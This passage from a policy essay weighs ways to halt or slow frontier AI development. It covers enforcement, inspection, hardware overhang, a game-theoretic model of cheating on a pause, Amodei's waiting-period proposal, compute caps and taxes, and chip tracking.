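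Krueger's plan would probably be the easiest to enforce in the long run but by far the hardest to adjust to. It could also be very expensive for governments. Scher and colleagues note that the US government must pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use, and even their own plan, which leaves most chips with their owners, might require taking some property.

### Self-reporting and the courts

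Brookings objected that a US moratorium would rely on companies' own reports, but this objection is weaker now that a frontier training run occupies a huge data centre for months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a temporary American pause as the simplest of its four options. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. An inspector could then compare a company's total computing with its customers' use, without having to understand every experiment. A company might still pass off training as work for customers. The AI Futures Project recommends the pause only as a stopgap.

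Brookings' other warning, of an immediate court challenge, still holds. A halt to all frontier training would give several very rich companies a reason to sue, and more time to pursue the case than the 18-day order against Fable 5 did. But, as with the German reactors, the main legal risk would come from improvising powers and skipping hearings. Congress could avoid that risk by passing a clear law before the halt began.

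A halt in one country would also leave foreign developers free to continue. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

### Must monitoring come first?

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that a pause cannot hold until governments can monitor it. Supporters of a halt partly agree. Fithian says the tools for checking how people use chips are still in development, and Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring built into the chips to take another two to five years. *The Closing Window* adds that even monitoring that worked perfectly could fail politically if governments believed their rivals could get round it.

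AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending human inspectors from the US and China into the leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, staff messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. This might let them verify even detailed limits, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. However, the companies would have to reveal their secrets to inspectors from a rival country, and inspectors at known companies would not find a secret project elsewhere.

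Governments could also switch off whatever they can't check, as the MIRI draft requires. A halt could then begin before the monitoring technology was ready, but customers would lose AI services in the meantime. In that case, acting quickly would make the halt harder to adjust to, more than it would make it harder to enforce.

### The danger of a permanent enforcer

Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". For more on this danger, she points to an essay by Matthew Barnett on the possibility of an indefinite pause.

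Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse the power to track researchers and control computing. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. They would limit abuse by sharing control between countries and defining the inspectors' powers narrowly. Their reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon, because to anyone else the surveillance is real and the danger it is meant to prevent is remote.

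The amount of surveillance depends on how many chips it takes to train a dangerous model. As long as it takes 100,000, inspectors can leave ordinary people alone. But suppose they start by watching every group of 10,000 chips, and better training methods cut the number of chips needed to a third each year. They would then have to watch groups of about 120 chips after four years (10,000 ÷ 3⁴) and about 14 after six (10,000 ÷ 3⁶) to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues themselves say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable, so they want to restrict research instead.

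A long halt therefore has to control either research or smaller and smaller computers, and either would give the authorities a great deal of power over private life. Belrose's objection is weak against a pause of a year or two but much stronger against one that lasts decades. Starting the halt gradually would not address the objection.

The MIRI draft also has a legitimacy problem. The executive council could amend the treaty without the other members' consent, and countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips from members. Governments with no vote might obey only while they feared punishment. By Levi's account of quasi-voluntary compliance, that would make the agreement more expensive to enforce.

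The Washington Free Beacon raises the opposite concern, that a treaty would be too weak. It points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers, and it mainly credits American military protection with stopping others. Three of the four never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later withdrew. This record is fairly good for nuclear weapons, but a similar record for AI would not satisfy the MIRI researchers, who think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

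### Hardware that improves during a pause

Another objection is that a pause could make later progress more sudden. During a pause, companies may build up unused hardware or know-how, called an overhang, that allows a jump in capability when the pause ends.

Suppose a company needs six months for its largest training run, and its computing power doubles every six months. If that growth continues through a two-year pause, the company will end up with 16 times as much computing power (2⁴). It could then repeat the old run in about 11 days (182 ÷ 16), or use the full six months for a run 16 times as large. Without the pause, it would have reached that size in several smaller steps, and researchers could have looked for new dangers at each one. If training methods also improved threefold each year, the six-month run would effectively be 144 times as large (16 × 3²).

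Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes, however, that research speeds up only with the square root of computing power, so 16 times the computing power makes it four times as fast. Gan mainly models cheating during a pause. Two countries stop, one of them six months behind, and their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower started cheating at the beginning of the pause, it would catch up with the leader in 12 months. At first, 81 per cent of its progress would come from copying the leader, which extra chips do not speed up. After two years, its own research would be four times as fast and it could catch up in 5.7 months.

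The leader would then have less than half as long to discover the breach and respond, so it would need closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving that cost would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start. These figures depend on assumed values and are not forecasts, but they show how a halt could become harder to enforce each month even if everyone obeyed. *AI breakout time* argues that better models speed up work on their successors, so the margin would also be smaller if governments waited and froze AI at a higher level.

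The size of the overhang depends largely on chip production. A ban that covered only training would let chip stocks grow. The hardwired pause would stop production of training chips, and the MIRI draft would let the executive council cap annual production of AI chips. Even without such limits, stocks might grow more slowly if companies expected a long pause, because they buy many of their chips for training. But demand for running existing models could keep sales high.

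Overhang also matters less where progress depends mainly on new ideas. A reader commenting at AI Impacts makes this point about technology in general, but adds that computing power may be the bottleneck for AI. A short pause carries little risk in either case, since six months of growth would only double the company's computing power.

At the other extreme, Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, as Gan describes it. If computing power doubled every six months during those five years, it would grow about 1,000-fold (2¹⁰). Few people would want companies to use all of that computing power as soon as the pause ended.

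Governments can lift a halt in steps even if they imposed it overnight. After the two-year pause in the example, a regulator could let the largest permitted training run double every six months, which would spread the 16-fold increase over two years instead of allowing it all at once. Inspectors would have to stay for those two more years, and companies with idle chips would press for a faster schedule.

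## Proposals to slow frontier AI in steps, and the cost of waiting

Several proposals of 2026 would let frontier AI advance at a limited speed from the start, and a regulator that lifts a halt in steps ends up doing the same. How fast a law lets AI advance is separate from how fast the law takes effect. For example, a law that only slows AI research could take effect overnight, while a ban could take years to phase in.

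### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei outlined a law for the largest American developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarise what he wants instead:

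- Developers would assess the risks of a powerful model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside firms would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much stronger model could not help to build the next one until perhaps 60 to 90 days had passed.
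- The government could stop the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed a set level without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system speeds up work on its successor. With a 90-day wait, at most four models a year could each help to build the next (365 ÷ 90 ≈ 4), however fast the research became. The wait would also have a larger proportional effect as AI development sped up. If a new model takes a year to develop, 90 days adds a quarter to that time, but if it takes a month, the wait makes the process four times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

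A waiting period would be much harder to observe than a data centre. Someone has to know which model a company's researchers are using and for what, so the rule depends heavily on evaluators inside the company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the proposal but doubts that it is strong enough. Companies that have already admitted evaluators withhold some of what employees can see, to protect trade secrets. A company could also write a risk report that satisfies the law but tells readers very little. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's AI law and kept another as its real policy.

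A block under a law like this would be as abrupt as the June order against Fable 5. But the developer would know in advance what could trigger it, and officials would already have staff on site.

Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the plan to itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next large training run from November to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. In The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

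The voluntary wait is 16 to 23 per cent as long as the one Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone (14 ÷ 90 and 14 ÷ 60). The gap suggests how much competition limits what a company will do alone, even when its chief executive believes in the measure. Others think the proposed law is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

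### A cap and a tax on research computing

Another way to slow AI is to limit the computing power that companies spend on research. felipecalerof notes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a model's final training run may take only about a tenth of a developer's research computing, though this figure comes mainly from one company in one year. The rest goes to experiments, which produce most improvements in training methods. A limit on training runs alone would not restrict those experiments.

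The essay recommends a hard cap on each company's research computing, a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs. The cap could rise over time, and a company could earn a higher one by showing that it could manage faster progress safely.

Suppose the law lets a company use up to 500,000 chips for research. The first 100,000 are untaxed, the next 200,000 are taxed at 20 per cent of their running cost, and the last 200,000 at 60 per cent. If a chip costs $10,000 a year to run, a company using 400,000 would spend $4 billion a year running them and another $1 billion on tax (200,000 × $2,000 + 100,000 × $6,000). A university with 5,000 chips would pay no tax.

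The argument for using both a cap and a tax is that they suit different kinds of harm. A cap gives the government direct control over quantity, which matters when crossing a certain level could be catastrophic. If harm grows smoothly with the pace of change, a tax lets the most valuable research continue and discourages the rest. However, the tax becomes less effective as AI becomes more profitable, because companies become willing to pay it.

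The essay objects to a six-month pause because the time it gains may come too early to be useful. Safety researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous level, and progress may speed up after the pause because of the chips and methods that accumulated during it. A slowdown that lasts through the dangerous stage would give researchers more time when it matters, but nobody knows in advance when that stage begins.

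This cap would be harder to enforce than a cap on training runs, because research consists of thousands of separate jobs. Inspectors could compare a company's total computing with its customers' use, as the AI Futures Project suggests for a pause, but the company could again mislabel its work. It could also split into several firms, each with its own cap. A cap on each company would bind only the leaders, so their competitors would catch up.

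### The White House Accord

The American government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

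The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before they know the standards. The EU's delays are much longer, but there too the duty comes before the guidance.

The Accord costs the government very little to enforce because it isn't binding. In Becker's terms, the legal penalty for breaking it is zero, and the companies' main reasons to comply are to protect their reputations and avoid stricter rules. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the Accord but warned that a single company abandoning its commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

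### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, sees these calls for regulation as self-serving. In October 2025 he had already accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering", as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its largest firms bend regulation to their own benefit.

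In a September 2026 post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He argued that they needed nobody's permission because they set the pace of the frontier, and that the fear of being sued over a damaging cyberattack already gave them a reason to be careful. When Amodei published his five principles, Sacks added that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that small firms, unlike giants, can't absorb. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan, quotes this reply.

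Sacks is right about fixed costs. A $5 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $5 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $10 million. The usual answer is to exempt small firms, as Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argued in 2025 and as the Frontier Act now before Congress would do. According to amuseonx's newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the act would require continuing assessment by licensed outside bodies only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. In the same newsletter, amuseonx worries that there will be too few licensed assessors, and that waiting for one could hold companies back as effectively as a ban.

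Amodei's proposal also includes terms that a company seeking protection would not normally want. It would leave AI companies open to lawsuits even if they followed every rule, and would let individual states pass stricter laws. A waiting period or a research cap would restrict the leading companies most, including Anthropic. The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing against licensing and audits than against these limits on speed.

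Sacks's challenge to slow down voluntarily is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic has shown that it can, to some extent. But two companies that slowed down together would have to trust each other and every competitor close behind.

Exempting small developers is safe only as long as building a dangerous model takes a great deal of money and computing power. Axios notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

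### A threshold that weakens every year

Peter Barnett of MIRI examines what happens when that stops being true. *The Closing Window* collects estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given ability falls. They range from threefold a year, the figure Scher and colleagues cite, to sixtyfold a year.

A 2025 Senate bill shows how rigid a compute threshold can be. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the energy secretary could change the definition only with Congress's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Suppose building a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations today, ten times the threshold. If that requirement falls threefold a year, it will drop below the threshold in about 25 months. If it falls sixtyfold a year, it will drop below in less than 7 months.

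The number of chips that inspectors have to look for falls just as quickly. The table assumes that each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and that a developer is willing to train for 100 days.

| Chips needed for the dangerous model | Requirement falls threefold a year | Requirement falls sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| After 1 year | 39,000 | 1,900 |
| After 2 years | 13,000 | 32 |
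| After 3 years | 4,300 | Fewer than 1 |

At the slower rate, a government could phase in its rules over three years and still only need to monitor large industrial sites, but at the faster rate it would have to monitor ordinary offices after two years. The EU postponed most of its high-risk rules by 16 months. During a delay of that length, the required computing would fall to less than a quarter at the slower rate (3^1.33 ≈ 4.3) and to about 1/235 at the faster one (60^1.33 ≈ 235).

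The top of this range is an extreme case, and nobody has shown that methods could keep improving sixtyfold for three years in a row. But recent evidence suggests that the pace is rising. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during the main first stage of its training. The evaluation organisation METR used those data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

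That figure can't be converted directly into a value between 3 and 60, because loss also falls when developers use more computing power. The Straits Times reports that METR separately found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If efficiency alone improved twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold (3²).

The phase-out of CFCs did not have this problem. A tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage whoever releases it and whenever they do so, so governments could write a schedule of falling limits and know roughly what each step would achieve. To write a schedule for computing power, they would have to guess how fast methods will improve. Even limits that halved each year would fall too slowly to keep up with the slowest estimate of that improvement in Barnett's range.

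Waiting also carries a risk that stricter rules cannot later undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers save many copies during training. Even a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that it had done so. The principles among Amodei's five that apply before or during training therefore matter most for this danger.

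Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return beforehand and concludes that governments should act early. But the same uncertainty means they might act years before they need to, so the argument is much stronger for measures with small downsides than for those with large ones.

### How long rivals can keep an agreement

Waiting affects international agreements too. In Gan's model of a pause between a leading country and a follower, each government decides at every review whether to keep the agreement or secretly resume development. The outcomes have invented values, which are the same for both countries:

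- 3.2 for secretly advancing without being stopped
- 2.5 for keeping a pause that the other side also keeps
- 1.0 for an open race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances

Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both end up in a race worth 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. Inspectors can change this. If they catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Let q be the chance of that. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

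q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires q to be at least 32 per cent. The inspectors need to reach that probability before the follower catches up with the paused leader, and they have less time to do so as chip stocks grow.

Faster inspection costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause (2.5 − 1.0) and will not pay more than that for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must detect cheating | Monitoring cost to each country |
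|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

The agreement in Gan's example ends at month 18.9 because the cost reaches 1.5. By then, the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months.

The mechanism is more believable than the date. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and changing other assumptions moves the date substantially. The agreement would last only until month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months instead of six, or if a country needed two months to restart its programme after catching a cheat. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, the agreement could not begin. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, it might last until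 month 25.5.

Two further assumptions are open to some doubt. The example treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat, but in Gan's own simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. The example also assumes that inspections need only be strong enough to deter cheating, but at that level a determined cheat still has a 68 per cent chance of success. A government that feared a single breach would want far more monitoring and would run out of time sooner.

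Gan also tests what happens when one country slows down while its rival races, which is closer to an American law passed without China. In this scenario, the leading country has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it develops AI without restraint. Requiring its researchers to use an older model, a rule much like Amodei's waiting period, lowers that to 68 per cent. But the combined risk from both countries rises from 80 to 87 per cent, because the rule slows the leader most near the end, when the models are most dangerous, and the rival can catch up.

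A steady limit on research reduces the combined risk more than a waiting period does. If the leader gives 5 per cent of its computing power to research on stronger models and 25 per cent to safety throughout, the risk falls to 41 per cent, although much of the improvement comes from the extra safety work. The percentages describe an invented scenario and depend on the assumption that the danger ends once either country finishes, so the ranking of the rules is more useful than the numbers.

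### Buying chips before the rules change

Buyers of AI chips have already acted in anticipation of new rules. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American export controls. About $1 billion of that was for some 100,000 A800 chips to be delivered that year, and the rest was for delivery in 2024. The US government extended its controls to the A800 that October.

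Something similar happened with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the tighter rules. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell them to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

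Not all of these orders were stockpiling, since Chinese companies also needed chips for a booming business, and not every order leads to a delivery. Still, the two cases fit an anticipation effect. Buyers acted on the warning they had, and a sudden licence requirement kept many of the chips from reaching them, at a high cost to the seller.

*The Closing Window* warns that governments might stockpile unmonitored chips before a worldwide limit on AI begins. A long public timetable would make this easier, and governments could keep using the chips to train models for years afterwards.

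### What governments can build early

Supporters of gradual action have a good reply to much of this. *The Closing Window* points out that slowing or steering AI needs largely the same monitoring as halting it, at least if governments want strong assurance that others are complying. Governments could start building that monitoring now without deciding whether they will ever want a halt.

Barnett's suggestions include recording where AI chips are, fitting new ones with devices that confirm their location, and encouraging small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Developers would also have to report their models' abilities and any serious incidents. None of these measures stops a training run. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, judges such steps by whether they would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even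 if the feared dangers never appeared. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would be worthwhile, but think it can't be done well without preparation.

Not every gradual measure builds this capacity. Officials would learn very little about where the chips are from a law that relied on risk reports and lawsuits. Amodei's plan goes further because he also supports bills to tighten export controls, including one that would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. The Business Times reports that legislators are trying to attach these bills to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026.

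Another argument for starting small is political. felipecalerof suggests that a weak early limit would be easier to accept, and that the government could then tighten or loosen it as evidence arrived. The same essay also gives a counterargument, that a government with the power to slow AI may use it when another tool would be better.

Delaying chip tracking would leave more untracked computing power to find. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every six months and location devices work only on new chips. If every new chip had one from today, untracked chips would supply a quarter of all computing power after one year and about 6 per cent (1/16) after two. If the requirement began a year later, untracked chips would still supply a quarter after two years, four times as much as without the delay.
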